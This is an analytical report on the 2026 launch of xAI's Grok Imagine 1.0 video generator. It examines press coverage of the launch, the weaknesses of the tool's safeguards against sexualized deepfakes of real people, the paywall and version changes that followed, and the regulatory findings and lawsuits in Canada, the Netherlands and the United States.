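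xAI's 2025 policy left the matter to users, who were supposed to disclose that they had used AI. By August 2026 its policy prohibited them from removing embedded watermarks or provenance metadata, which implies that at least some of Grok's output carried them by then. Whether clips from February did is unknown.

Someone who found a sexual image of themselves also had few options at the time of the release. Under the 2025 policy, users were to report content within Grok or by emailing xAI. If a stranger made the image in a private chat, the person pictured would normally find out only if the stranger shared it. In May, xAI introduced a dedicated form that people could use without an account, and promised to remove reported images within 48 hours (*Reporting non-consensual intimate content*, 2026).

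According to Mondaq (2026), the Canadian commissioner found that the privacy assessment the companies finished in March "did not accurately reflect" the tool's risks.

No published test from the first weeks of February is identified as measuring how version 1.0 handled photos of real people. The nearest evidence is a single video from 9 March, when Offlimits, a Dutch organization that works against online abuse, used Grok to turn a photo of a real person into a sexualized clip. Offlimits submitted screenshots to the court in Amsterdam. xAI's side had categorically denied the same day that Grok still allowed such material. Reports of the case don't identify the model version, though version 1.0 had been out for five weeks. One video can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that the safeguards xAI dated to 20 January did not reliably stop Grok from making sexualized videos of real people.

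## How the press described the timing of the launch

Of nine English-language articles about the release of Grok Imagine 1.0, six mention the investigations and three mostly repeat xAI's announcement. The nine are not a random sample, so they can't show how the press as a whole covered the launch.

Social Media Today (2026) covered the release on launch day. Business Today and eWeek published their articles on 3 February, and TechSpot and The American Bazaar published theirs that day or later. DeepLearning.AI covered the release weeks later, in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. The Storyboard18 articles, LatestLY's *Grok Imagine 1.0 Launched* (2026) and Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) do not mention the investigations.

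None of the writers describes testing the new model, and none quotes a person whose picture Grok had altered.

| Article | Date in 2026 | Where the investigations appear | Safeguards | Whom it quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Media Today | 2 February | First sentence | X limited images and video, but the limits work poorly | xAI |
| Business Today | 3 February | Last paragraph, with the backlash also in the first | Names none | xAI |
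| eWeek | 3 February | Second half, with "safety controversies" in the headline | Paywall and improved "guardrails" in January | xAI; the Paris prosecutor, via NBC News |
| TechSpot | 3 February or later | Near the end, with the controversy also in the opening | X added some, but many users reportedly bypassed them | xAI and users |
| The American Bazaar | 3 February or later | Middle | xAI restricted the images, but the standalone app reportedly still made them | xAI, a user and the ICO |
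| *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* | Late March or later | Background section | xAI promised a fix, but the problem persisted | Nobody directly; cites Reuters |
| Storyboard18 | 2 February or later | Nowhere | Nothing | Musk; paraphrases xAI |
| LatestLY | 2 February | Nowhere | Nothing | Nobody directly; paraphrases xAI |
| Artificial Intelligence Pulse | 2 February | Nowhere | Nothing | xAI and one of its engineers |

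### How prominent the investigations were

Social Media Today's writer began by doubting the timing, then took up xAI's figure of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days. How many of them were "adult in nature", the writer asked, and how many showed people who would have preferred not to appear? These were good questions, but xAI had published nothing that would let an outsider answer them. A fair part of the article is about something else, whether AI video can compete with the work of skilled filmmakers. (The writer thinks it can't.)

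Business Today called it "an odd time" for a launch in the first paragraph of its article and "a critical juncture" for xAI in the last. Only three of the article's roughly 16 sentences concern the controversy. Most of the others describe features or repeat xAI's performance claims, including that Grok beat OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo on speed and cost. The launch figures support that claim on both counts for Sora 2 Pro, but only on cost for Veo.

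eWeek gave the controversy about as much space as the product. Its article also covers the Paris search, the summonses for Musk and Yaccarino, and the ICO's new investigation, all of which came the day after the release. The writer introduced the French news with the word "Separately", which was right, since nothing links the search to the launch. Even so, a reader could easily come away thinking that xAI released the tool while police were in X's offices.

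DeepLearning.AI wrote mainly for people choosing a video model and covered the investigations in a short section called "Behind the news". Its article calls Sora "now-shuttered". According to Bloomberg, OpenAI dropped Sora in the week of 25 March, so the article came out at least seven weeks after the launch. The article also ran in *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, an issue of the company's newsletter, The Batch. The brevity is easier to excuse because DeepLearning.AI had already published a separate article on the scandal, *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, which covers regulators in several countries and letters from three US senators asking Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

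The short section also points out, as most of the others do not, that Grok's video generator was part of a social network, unlike those from Google, OpenAI and Runway, so users could make a clip and publish it in the same place. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, had made a similar point about image editing, telling the Washington Post that merging xAI's editing tools into X had let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed, and that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services (Siddiqui and colleagues).

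Storyboard18 left the controversy out of its launch article, although it had reported on Malaysia's response to Grok in January. LatestLY gave its own article a trust score of five out of five, on the grounds that it had checked the information against xAI's account on X. That check can confirm only that xAI made the announcement, not that it was true. The article also states as fact that Grok Imagine was "outpacing competitors combined", though xAI's Ethan He had given no figures for competitors to support the comparison.

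LatestLY published its report at 1:17 p.m. on 2 February in India, which was 11:47 p.m. on Sunday, 1 February, in California. xAI must have announced version 1.0 by then, which explains why CNET dated the release to Sunday and most other outlets to Monday.

### Which claims had support on the day

Social Media Today correctly referred to "various ongoing investigations". A few days earlier, Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* had listed the EU, Canadian and Japanese inquiries, along with the letter from 35 attorneys general. Business Today was also correct, though vague, in saying that "global regulators" were investigating xAI.

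However, none of the nine articles mentions California or Canada, whose open cases were the ones that covered xAI itself, the company that makes Grok Imagine. The articles that name authorities mention the French, the British or the EU.

The claim that X's safeguards were weak also had good support by 2 February. Social Media Today attributed it to "researchers" without naming any. These can't have been the Reuters tests, which were published the next day, but CBS News and others had already published similar results. The American Bazaar specified that the standalone app could reportedly still make the images, which matches what reporters found in January. TechSpot wrote that users had "bypassed" the restrictions, which makes getting the images sound harder than it was. In several of the January tests, reporters got them simply by using a version of Grok that the announced restrictions didn't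 cover.

Social Media Today made one mistake in X's favour when it wrote that X had agreed to limit Grok's "image and video generation". X's January announcement covered only images, so readers would have wrongly thought that the limits applied to the kind of tool xAI was releasing.

eWeek described the paywall more accurately. Fortune had reported in January that the vast majority of users could no longer generate images, although the standalone app still let them do it for free. eWeek wrote only that xAI had put "some features" behind a paywall.

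eWeek wrote that people had used Grok to make "millions of nonconsensual sexual images", although neither of the large counts, by the New York Times and the CCDH, had measured consent. TechSpot described the same research more carefully, referring to about three million "revealing pictures". But it wrongly dated Grok Imagine's ability to make explicit images to late 2025. Spicy mode had been producing nudity since August of that year.

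CNET ran the harshest headline, *After Rampant AI-Powered Abuse, Grok Doubles Down With a New Video Generator*. The article begins by referring to "millions of reports of AI-enabled abuse", but the figures it then gives are for images, not reports. It also describes the CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images of children as "deepfake porn", although the CCDH's definition included swimwear and underwear.

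These errors don't undermine the basic criticism of the timing, but they show how much the launch coverage relied on other people's work. eWeek took the Paris prosecutor's quotation from NBC News, TechSpot relied on the CCDH, and DeepLearning.AI relied on Reuters. That is normal for short product news, but it means that several articles repeating a claim about Grok's safeguards shouldn't count as several pieces of evidence.

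### The suggestion that weak safeguards were deliberate

Social Media Today wrote that X's safeguards weren't very effective, and added that this "may also be by design." To support this inference, it pointed to Musk's permissive views on speech and to Grok's companion characters, which xAI built to engage in sexual chat. It also cited reports that Musk may have encouraged "spicy" interactions to increase use, and that X went ahead despite repeated warnings from its safety team.

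Those last two points match the Washington Post investigation published the same day, although Social Media Today doesn't name its source. The German outlet heise online drew a similar conclusion from the Post's article, using the words "possibly calculated" in the headline of its *Media report*. That headline is another interpretation of the Post's evidence and doesn't add to it.

In an earlier CNN article, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, Gold cited a source with knowledge of xAI who said that Musk held a staff meeting in the weeks before the scandal where he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator. A second source said that staff had repeatedly raised concerns about inappropriate content, including with Musk. If both accounts are right, Musk wanted fewer restrictions despite having heard the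 warnings.

But CNN did not name either source, and Musk could have been complaining about refusals of harmless requests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that guardrails slow responses down, use more computing power and sometimes block acceptable requests. A company might therefore choose weaker safeguards to avoid these problems without wanting anyone to make abusive images. That would still be a bad and deliberate choice, but accusing a company of it is different from accusing it of wanting such images made.

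xAI did benefit from the attention. Downloads of Grok rose 72 percent in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December, the market research firm Sensor Tower told the Post, and Musk boasted about the app's rankings. This shows that the scandal didn't drive users away, and perhaps attracted some. It doesn't show that anyone planned it. After the scandal xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one for building models to detect abusive content. That fits poorly with a plan to keep the safeguards weak, although posting a job advertisement costs a company very little.

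The strength of the evidence for "by design" depends on what the phrase means. xAI clearly designed Grok to make sexual content, since Musk said publicly that it should allow some nudity of imaginary adults. It is plausible that managers knew the protections for real people were poor and released the tools anyway, but most of the evidence for this comes from anonymous former staff. No published evidence shows that Musk or xAI wanted people to make nonconsensual images.

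In March, the Paris prosecutor's office went well beyond what Social Media Today had suggested, saying that the controversy itself "may have been deliberately generated" to raise the value of X and xAI, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) reports that the office had passed this suspicion to the US authorities. No court had ruled on it.

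Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, made an accusation closer to Social Media Today's when he sued on 23 November, saying the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company replied that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively" to get around its protections. Virginia filed a similar case the same day. The claim in Scripps News' headline, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026), is the easiest part of the allegations to prove, but proving that xAI built a setting to produce nudity would not by itself prove that it meant the setting for pictures of real people.

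### Whether xAI should have waited

The case that the timing was poor doesn't depend on xAI's intentions. On 2 February, authorities were still investigating whether X and xAI could control their existing image tools. CBS News had shown a week earlier that Grok would still depict a real person in transparent swimwear, and Indonesia had restored access to Grok only the day before. xAI then released a tool that made longer and more convincing videos, suggested using it on family photos, and didn't mention safeguards. If those safeguards failed, most of the harm would fall on the people in the photos, whereas a delay would mainly hurt xAI.

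None of the nine articles quotes anyone defending the date, but a defender could reasonably argue that a company that stopped releasing products until every regulator had finished could fall years behind its rivals. Investigations are slow, and the European Commission was still pursuing its first case against X, opened in December 2023, when version 1.0 came out. No authority is known to have ordered xAI to pause. A defender could add that xAI had been preparing the release for months, and that the scandal was about edited still images, whereas version 1.0 was a video generator.

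Ethan He, who worked on the model, supports the claim about preparation. In Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, a podcast interview recorded after he left xAI, he said that the company had no data, infrastructure or model for video when he joined in mid-2025. A few engineers then built version 0.9 in three months. Artificial Intelligence Pulse reports a LinkedIn post in which he said version 1.0 came three months after version 0.9. By that timetable, work on version 1.0 began around the start of November, well before the surge in sexualized images, and continued for about a month after it.

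The same account makes a short delay look easier to justify. A team that could build a video model from scratch in three months could probably have spent a few more weeks testing how it handled photos of real people. xAI could have launched later than 2 February without waiting for the European Commission to finish its investigation.

The argument about a different function is weaker because the concerns already included video. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* reported in January that people were using the video generator on Grok's website and app to make extremely graphic sexual material. Early that month, according to Gold, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission was looking "very seriously" into explicit output from spicy mode. The American Bazaar noted that when the ICO announced its investigation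 on 3 February, it referred to Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualized "image and video content". xAI couldn't have read that statement before the launch, but it had every reason to know about the earlier complaints.

WIRED also wrote that this video generation was not available on X at the time, while TechSpot and Business Today described version 1.0 as a tool for people on X. If all three were right, the launch would have been more than a routine upgrade, because it brought the video generator to a platform where users could publish the results immediately. But the Canadian privacy commissioner found that Grok Imagine had been available in Grok in X since July 2025, so WIRED may have meant only the more advanced video functions.

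The investigations alone gave xAI little reason to postpone the release indefinitely, but its safeguards had unresolved problems, which was a good reason to delay until it had tested them on video. xAI could also have answered some of the criticism on launch day by explaining what the tool would refuse to do with a photo of a real person. eWeek wrote that the release raised new questions about content moderation, and TechSpot called its effect on Grok's output "unclear", but none of the nine articles mentions asking xAI for an explanation.

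## Changes to Grok Imagine after the launch

Grok Imagine changed in two main ways after February 2026. xAI ended free access around 19 March, and by November it was selling a more capable video model, version 1.5. Neither change addressed what Grok refuses to make. X and xAI say they have also strengthened their safeguards, but outsiders have published little evidence of how much.

### The end of free access in March

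At the launch, people without a subscription could probably still make videos at grok.com and in the Grok app. CTech's *New Grok Imagine limits spark user fury* quotes users complaining that this had stopped by 20 March. One said there had been a free allowance "1-2 days ago", and another missed the free six-second videos. Reddit users reported that new accounts, private browser windows and the mobile apps all led straight to a prompt to subscribe.

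Some subscribers also complained, saying xAI had cut their quotas by up to 80 percent, to about ten videos every eight hours, or 30 a day. xAI made no official statement at the time.

The @Grok account apologized on 20 March for a "video quota glitch" and said that fixes were coming. But according to a 23 March post reproduced in LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers*, an xAI employee had confirmed that the tool was for paying users only "in the near term", with no date for a reversal. So xAI had ended free access on purpose, even if there was also a glitch. It is less clear which subscription people needed, since LatestLY names SuperGrok but a user quoted by CTech said that X Premium was enough.

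The post gave user growth as the reason for the March paywall. Many Reddit users suspected that the deepfakes and lawsuits were the real cause. Growth is plausible because executives had said in February that Grok Imagine was making 50 million videos a day, and free users don't pay for the computing power their videos use. If so, the paywall was meant to control costs, though it may also have reduced abuse. In January, by contrast, X had presented its paywall for the @Grok account as a safeguard.

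### Why a paywall doesn't change what Grok refuses

A paywall changes who can use an image tool without changing which requests the tool accepts. If a subscriber uploads a stranger's photo and asks for a sexualized version, the request goes through the same filters as it did before free users lost access. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about the restrictions on X.

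Futurism noted that the January paywall had the same limitation. Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

A paywall can reduce the number of abusive images, so "not effective" is a little too strong if that is the aim. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive requests and Grok complies with 67 percent of them, the rate Reuters found in late January, producing 670 images. If a paywall drives away nine-tenths of the requests, Grok makes 67 images. But the compliance rate is still 67 percent, and the people in those 67 images are no better protected than before. The reduction in images might also be smaller than the drop in users, because someone determined to make such pictures is probably more willing to pay than someone who is only curious.

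Payment also makes users easier to identify, but that matters little when nobody reports an image that a user made privately.

The March paywall did not change access to the API, where customers had always paid. Other companies could still offer Grok's video model in their products on whatever terms they chose.

### Musk's promise and version 1.5

Bloomberg reported that on 25 March, in the same week OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, Musk promised that "the next Grok Imagine release will be epic" and added, "We are doubling down." Days earlier, according to CTech, annoyed Grok subscribers had been talking about switching to Sora.

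The next numbered version, 1.5, appeared first as a preview, which Cloudflare offered to software developers. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* describes it as better in quality than the previous generation and able to generate, edit and extend videos of up to 15 seconds. By late November xAI was selling version 1.5 without the preview label, along with a cheaper model called 1.5-lite. The company's product page listed nothing newer, so 1.5 appears to be the current version in December 2026.

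The maximum video length is the same as in the API at launch. The larger change is that customers can supply more material for a single video. Version 1.5 accepts up to 14 reference images and three voice references, and customers can specify the first and last frames as well as frames in between. The API now also offers 1080p, up from 720p in January.

These functions help advertisers and filmmakers keep a character's appearance and voice consistent between clips. They could also make a fake video of a real person more convincing. A dozen photos from a woman's public profile can give the model far more information about her appearance than a single picture would. xAI doesn't state on its product page whether the filters are stricter when the references show a real person.

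The same page advertises "virtual try-on", in which a customer uploads a photo of a person and a picture of a garment and receives a video of the person wearing it. This is useful to shops, but it is technically close to what users did to strangers' photos in January. A swimwear shop could legitimately want a video of a consenting customer in a bikini, but the two uploaded pictures would not show whether the person pictured had agreed.

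A filter can't apply xAI's August ban on undressing real people to every swimwear video without some way of checking consent. A strict filter would block some legitimate videos, and a loose one would allow some abusive ones. xAI could ask business customers to obtain and record consent. The product page doesn't mention such a requirement, although xAI's terms for developers may.

Version 1.5 also made access cheaper for some customers. The lite model starts at two cents per second for 480p video with sound, or 20 cents for a ten-second clip. In January, a clip of that length cost 70 cents with the original model. The lowest API price therefore fell by about 70 percent, though at a low resolution, in the same year that xAI ended free use in its own apps.

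### The safeguards X and xAI say they have added

By November, xAI stated on its API product page that all generated images and videos go through automatic moderation and that content violating its policies "may be blocked", which doesn't commit the company to blocking all such content. The statement partly answers a question left open at the launch, since it means that xAI checks the finished clip. The page doesn't specify what the system looks for, or whether xAI also checks the uploaded photo and the written request.

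Some evidence suggests that xAI tightened its filters soon after the launch. CTech describes a series of changes in the weeks before 20 March that users disliked, starting with stricter moderation. People annoyed about losing functions had no reason to exaggerate xAI's caution for its benefit. But they may have been complaining about harmless requests that the filters blocked by mistake, so their complaints don't prove that Grok had become better at protecting real people. Some Reddit users also said that xAI had blocked almost all access from outside the United States except through a virtual private network. The company does not appear to have confirmed this.

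Other measures apply after someone has made an image, including the reporting form that xAI introduced in May. According to So (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon attorneys general lodge suits over Grok images*, the company also says it reports offenders to the police, and it has sued users in federal court at least three times over nonconsensual explicit images and CSAM. Lawsuits may deter some people, but three cases are very few compared with the millions of sexualized images from January, even if only a small share of those were illegal.

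On 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued the companies, X's safety team said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It blamed users and said the company had tightened its protections, Popular AI reports. xAI said it tests its safeguards and adjusts them "as abusers change tactics" (So).

This is a reasonable description of how companies maintain filters, but neither statement, as reported, gives the date of any particular change, the number of blocked requests or the failure rate before and after. X's ban of 14 January and xAI's August policy both cover more than the safety team's word "explicit" does.

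The table groups the changes by effect. "Unknown" means that xAI may have changed its filters at the same time but has not published enough information to tell.

| Change in 2026 | Who could use Grok Imagine | What it could make | What it refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of free access, about 19 March | Only subscribers in xAI's own apps | No change | No change from the paywall itself |
| Lower quotas for subscribers, March | No change | Fewer videos per person | No change from the quotas themselves |
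| Stricter moderation, by March, according to users | No change | No change | More requests, of unclear kinds |
| Reporting form, May | No change | No change | No change, but people could get existing images removed |
| Revised acceptable use policy, August | No change | No change | Broader written ban, with an unknown effect on the filters |
| Version 1.5, on sale by November | Lower starting price through the API | More references, including voices | Unknown |

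### New images and images still online

Evidence about Grok's later output often mixes two problems. The first is that Grok makes new sexualized images on request, which depends on its filters at the time. The second is that older images stay online unless the company finds and deletes them. Perfect filters installed in February would not have removed a January video still on grok.com, and deleting that video would not have stopped anyone from making another.

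The sexualized video that Offlimits made with Grok on 9 March is evidence of the first problem. NewsX reports that NBC News found more evidence in April: dozens of nonconsensual sexualized images of real people that users had shared publicly on X in the previous month. NBC also found that people had found ways around the restrictions, according to NewsX. A few of the images could have been reposts of older pictures, but together with the Offlimits video they make it very likely that Grok was still producing new ones.

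NBC's count of dozens in a month isn't comparable to the CCDH's estimate of 3 million in eleven days, because reporters can count only what they find. Still, output on the scale of early January would be hard to miss, so public output on X had almost certainly fallen a long way by April. This fits the drop that AI Forensics found in mid-January. NBC's review can't show whether private output also fell.

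WIRED's June investigation found that grok.com still hosted highly sexualized deepfakes of prominent women months after xAI had promised to crack down, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). xAI removed the material after WIRED asked about it.

The finding reflects badly on xAI's efforts to find old material, but it doesn't by itself establish that Grok's filters were failing in June, because users could have made the images before xAI tightened the filters. The images showed famous women, whose faces are far easier for software to recognize than those of ordinary people, and the files were on xAI's own website. xAI could have found them, as reporters did. The reporting form was available by then, but it couldn't help women who didn't know the images existed.

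In the most recent test, Virginia's investigators tried Grok shortly before the state sued and got inconsistent results, Popular AI reports. Although they were gathering evidence for a lawsuit, they did not describe Grok as failing every time. Their results suggest that the filters were working at least some of the time in November.

An inconsistent filter protects people less than it may seem to, however, because a user can simply try again. Suppose that it blocks 80 percent of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

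1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. In practice attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that recognizes a forbidden request will often recognize it again, and a company can suspend an account after repeated violations. But the share of single requests that Grok refuses will usually overstate how well it protects someone from a persistent user.

None of this measures how much the safeguards improved after February. No academic or non-profit group appears to have published a test of Grok's later filters with a known number of requests, so the Reuters tests of January remain the best baseline. They would take little work to repeat. If reporters made the same 43 requests as in late January, again using photos of consenting colleagues, and Grok refused every one, the true compliance rate for such requests would probably be below about 7 percent, a clear improvement on 67 percent.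 (When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval is roughly 3/n.) X or xAI could have commissioned such a test at any point since the launch.

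## Findings and lawsuits from February to December 2026

Of the five investigations open when xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0, only Canada's appears to have produced a published finding by early December 2026. A Dutch court ordered the companies to stop Grok from making nonconsensual nude images. Two US states, one US city and people shown in the images have sued. No US court appears to have decided yet whether xAI is liable for what Grok made.

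### The Canadian finding

Canada's privacy commissioner published the finding in June. The case was about personal information, which includes recognizable photos. Canadian law generally requires a business to get people's consent before using their information, and it allows only uses that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The commissioner could therefore examine a bikini edit that might not be explicit enough to break a law on intimate images.

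Several criticisms concern the companies' failure to assess the risk. xAI rated sexualized deepfakes a low risk, and a company that expects few problems has little reason to build strict filters.

The companies replied that they had never intended Grok to make such images and that users had disguised their requests. Even if true, this is only a partial answer, because privacy law mainly governs how a business uses someone's information, and the companies lacked consent regardless of what they intended.

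The commissioner was also unconvinced by the newer safeguards. The companies' March privacy assessment still understated the risks, and xAI could hardly show that its changes had reduced harmful deepfakes from standalone Grok because it had no reliable count of them.

The commissioner does not appear to have gone to the Federal Court to enforce the recommendations so far.

### Investigations without a published decision

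Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into X in February. The commission enforces the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, against companies whose EU base is in Ireland. Like the ICO's investigation in Britain, the Irish inquiry is about the use of people's data, so it could cover edits that users never posted. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

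The Irish commission, Ofcom, the European Commission and the UK Information Commissioner's Office do not appear to have published any decision on Grok's images. So no regulator has said publicly whether X should have assessed version 1.0 under the Digital Services Act before offering it in the EU.

California's attorney general has not announced a result either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, describes the two suits of 23 November as the first by US states over the issue, so California had not sued in the ten months after it sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. It may still be gathering evidence, or the January restrictions may have made a lawsuit seem less urgent.

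The Paris prosecutor summoned Musk to an interview on 20 April, which the office described as voluntary. He did not attend, and the case continued without him. In May the prosecutor asked investigating judges to take over. In France, these judges collect evidence for and against the suspects and decide whether to send a case to trial. The request moved the case to a more formal stage, but it was not a finding that anyone had committed a crime.

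### The Dutch court order

The quickest result came from Amsterdam, where Offlimits took the companies to court. After a hearing in March, the court banned Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images, PPC Land and Tech Policy Press reported.

The single video that Offlimits made on 9 March was enough to contradict xAI's categorical denial. Regulators usually have to investigate a company's whole system before reaching a decision, which takes much longer.

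### Suits by people in the pictures

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in January over sexualized images of her that Grok had made at other users' request. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. That argument would be weaker against someone who had never used Grok or X or accepted the terms.

An anonymous woman filed a class action against xAI in a federal court in California on 23 January, ten days before the release of version 1.0. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes Grok as a chatbot that "humiliates and sexually exploits women and girls" by undressing them in deepfakes. She sued on behalf of everyone in a similar position, but a judge must approve the group before the case can proceed for all of them. Identifying its members could be hard because none of the large January counts measured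 consent, and many people probably don't know that someone altered their photo.

Three teenagers in Tennessee sued on 16 March. According to Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, they allege that abusers used one plaintiff's school yearbook and homecoming photos to generate illegal sexual material and spread it online. In January, 35 attorneys general had asked xAI to let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. That setting would not have helped if the abusers already had the school photos.

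One legal theory in suits of this kind is defective design, in which the plaintiff argues that a product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, usually by pointing to a safer design the maker could have used. St. Clair makes this claim about Grok. The Reuters tests from January, in which three rival chatbots refused every request, would help a plaintiff argue that a safer design was available.

xAI has two obvious defences. It can argue that software is a service rather than a product, a question on which American courts have disagreed, and that the user caused the harm by breaking its rules. The second argument is weaker if the misuse was predictable. Users were asking the @Grok account to undress women in May 2025, so by the following January xAI could hardly have been surprised.

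The British MP Jess Asato brought a case in June. People in Britain can claim compensation for distress when a company misuses their personal data, even if they lost no money. Such a claim fits Grok's typical bikini edits better than laws on intimate images do, because it depends on how the company used the photo rather than on how much of the body the result shows. The claimant still has to show which company was responsible for that use, which could be complicated because xAI runs the @Grok account on X Corp's network.

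### Baltimore's consumer protection case

Baltimore sued xAI, X Corp. and SpaceX on 24 March. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the companies broke the city's consumer protection ordinance by presenting Grok and X as safe while Grok itself made the images that their rules banned. The city's lawyers told Insurance Journal (2026) that Baltimore is the largest city to have sued xAI over deepfakes.

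The ordinance uses the definitions in Maryland's consumer law, so the city only has to show that a statement could mislead people, not that any resident believed it. The city also calls the companies' conduct unfair, regardless of what they promised, because Grok can use a person's photo without that person knowing or taking part. People who have never used Grok can't avoid this harm by reading its terms.

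As evidence of deception, the complaint cites X's "zero tolerance" rule on child sexual exploitation and xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people. It also quotes Yaccarino's written testimony to the US Senate in January 2024, which said X's rule could cover computer-generated images. The testimony predates Grok's first image generator by about seven months, so Grok's images can't have made it false at the time. The more useful allegation is that the companies' rules were still in force on 30 January 2026, after Grok had publicly produced images that broke them for weeks.

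Some of the other evidence looks weak. The city treats posts by the @Grok account about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, but a chatbot wrote them. It also attributes to the companies a web page that promised spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people". Such a specific promise would help the city's case, but the page's site uses the Grok Imagine name and isn't on either of xAI's usual domains, so the city may have to show that xAI wrote or approved it.

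The complaint also misstates some of the January numbers. It says Grok sexualized more than 3 million images in the eleven days after Musk's bikini post of 31 December, but the period the CCDH studied began two days before the post. One paragraph describes the New York Times's 1.8 million as images of real women, men and children. The Times counted only images of women, as a later paragraph correctly says, and did not establish that all the women were real. These errors don't change the scale of the problem, but the companies' lawyers will probably notice them.

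To estimate how many residents the companies exposed to these images or to the risk of them, the city scales down the number of American X users by population and arrives at 175,000 to 180,000 account holders. Its own inputs give a slightly lower figure:

103.96 million × 565,000 / 340 million ≈ 173,000.

The difference is small. It matters less than the assumptions that Baltimore residents use X at the national rate and that every account holder was exposed.

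The city wants the maximum penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers, and the surrender of profits. It also wants the court to order changes to the product's design and marketing. If that order specified what Grok must refuse, it could help the people in the pictures more than the money would.

The complaint repeatedly describes Grok as the creator of the images, with users only prompting it, probably to get around Section 230's protection for websites. The city also says its claims concern the companies' own design and marketing. Both arguments seem sound to me as a matter of ordinary language, but the companies can still argue that a user who uploads a photo and describes the edit supplied the essential content.

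### Virginia and Oregon

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, and Oregon's, Dan Rayfield, filed "separate but similar" lawsuits on 23 November (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*). Virginia sued in Richmond and Oregon in Multnomah County, which includes Portland. Both named SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies that formerly used the xAI name. Stanciuc reports that SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

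Virginia relies on its Consumer Protection Act. According to Popular AI, the state alleges that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and deliberately concealed the risks. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) describes the people misled as the millions of Virginians with X accounts.

Jones also alleges in the complaint that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a "lagging product", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), an Associated Press report. The allegation fits what former employees, mostly anonymous, told the Washington Post. The lawsuit allows Virginia to demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, which could produce better evidence than the press has had.

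Oregon's case goes further, alleging under the state's Unlawful Trade Practices Act that the companies misled consumers about safety and failed to disclose serious defects they knew about. It also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was "unconscionable", meaning grossly unfair. This claim could succeed even if the court found the companies' safety statements too vague to mislead anyone.

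Silverman reports that the state says Grok lacked protections including adequate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave before its release), filters on both requests and results, outside evaluations, and monitoring of how users got around the restrictions. Grok already refused some requests and blurred some results in 2025, so xAI had some filters, and the dispute will be over whether they were adequate. Because xAI published no safety testing for version 1.0, its internal records will matter.

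News reports differ on which images spicy mode could use, and the difference could be important. In Silverman's account of the Oregon complaint, the mode turned AI-generated images into sexualized videos. Stanciuc writes that the states allege a user could start from an existing photo of a person. In August 2025, the consumer groups found the spicy option only on pictures Grok had generated. xAI may have changed this later, but the states would need to show when. They don't need spicy mode to show that Grok undressed people in real photos, because the @Grok account did that without it.

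### Oregon's figures on child exploitation reports

Oregon also cites data from the CyberTipline, the US system through which companies report suspected child exploitation, as evidence about Grok's safeguards. Reports from X Corp. and xAI rose 88 percent, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

The timing of the increase is consistent with a link to Grok, but the totals cover suspected child exploitation of every kind, including ordinary uploads to X. Oregon would need a breakdown by source to show how many of the additional 103,384 reports involved Grok. Reports can also rise because a company's detection improves. French prosecutors had worried about a fall in X's reports about France. Both concerns can be reasonable, because the number of reports depends on how much abusive material there is and how much of it the company finds.

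The state also alleges, more damagingly, that of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had submitted since the beginning of 2025, fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable because the rest lacked information investigators needed. If that is right, at most about one report in ten was immediately useful. Detection tools can't account for the missing information, since a company that runs an image generator should normally have at least some information about the account that made a request.

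### What the states could win

Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). Oregon's limit is $25,000. The maximum total in each state will depend on what a court counts as one violation.

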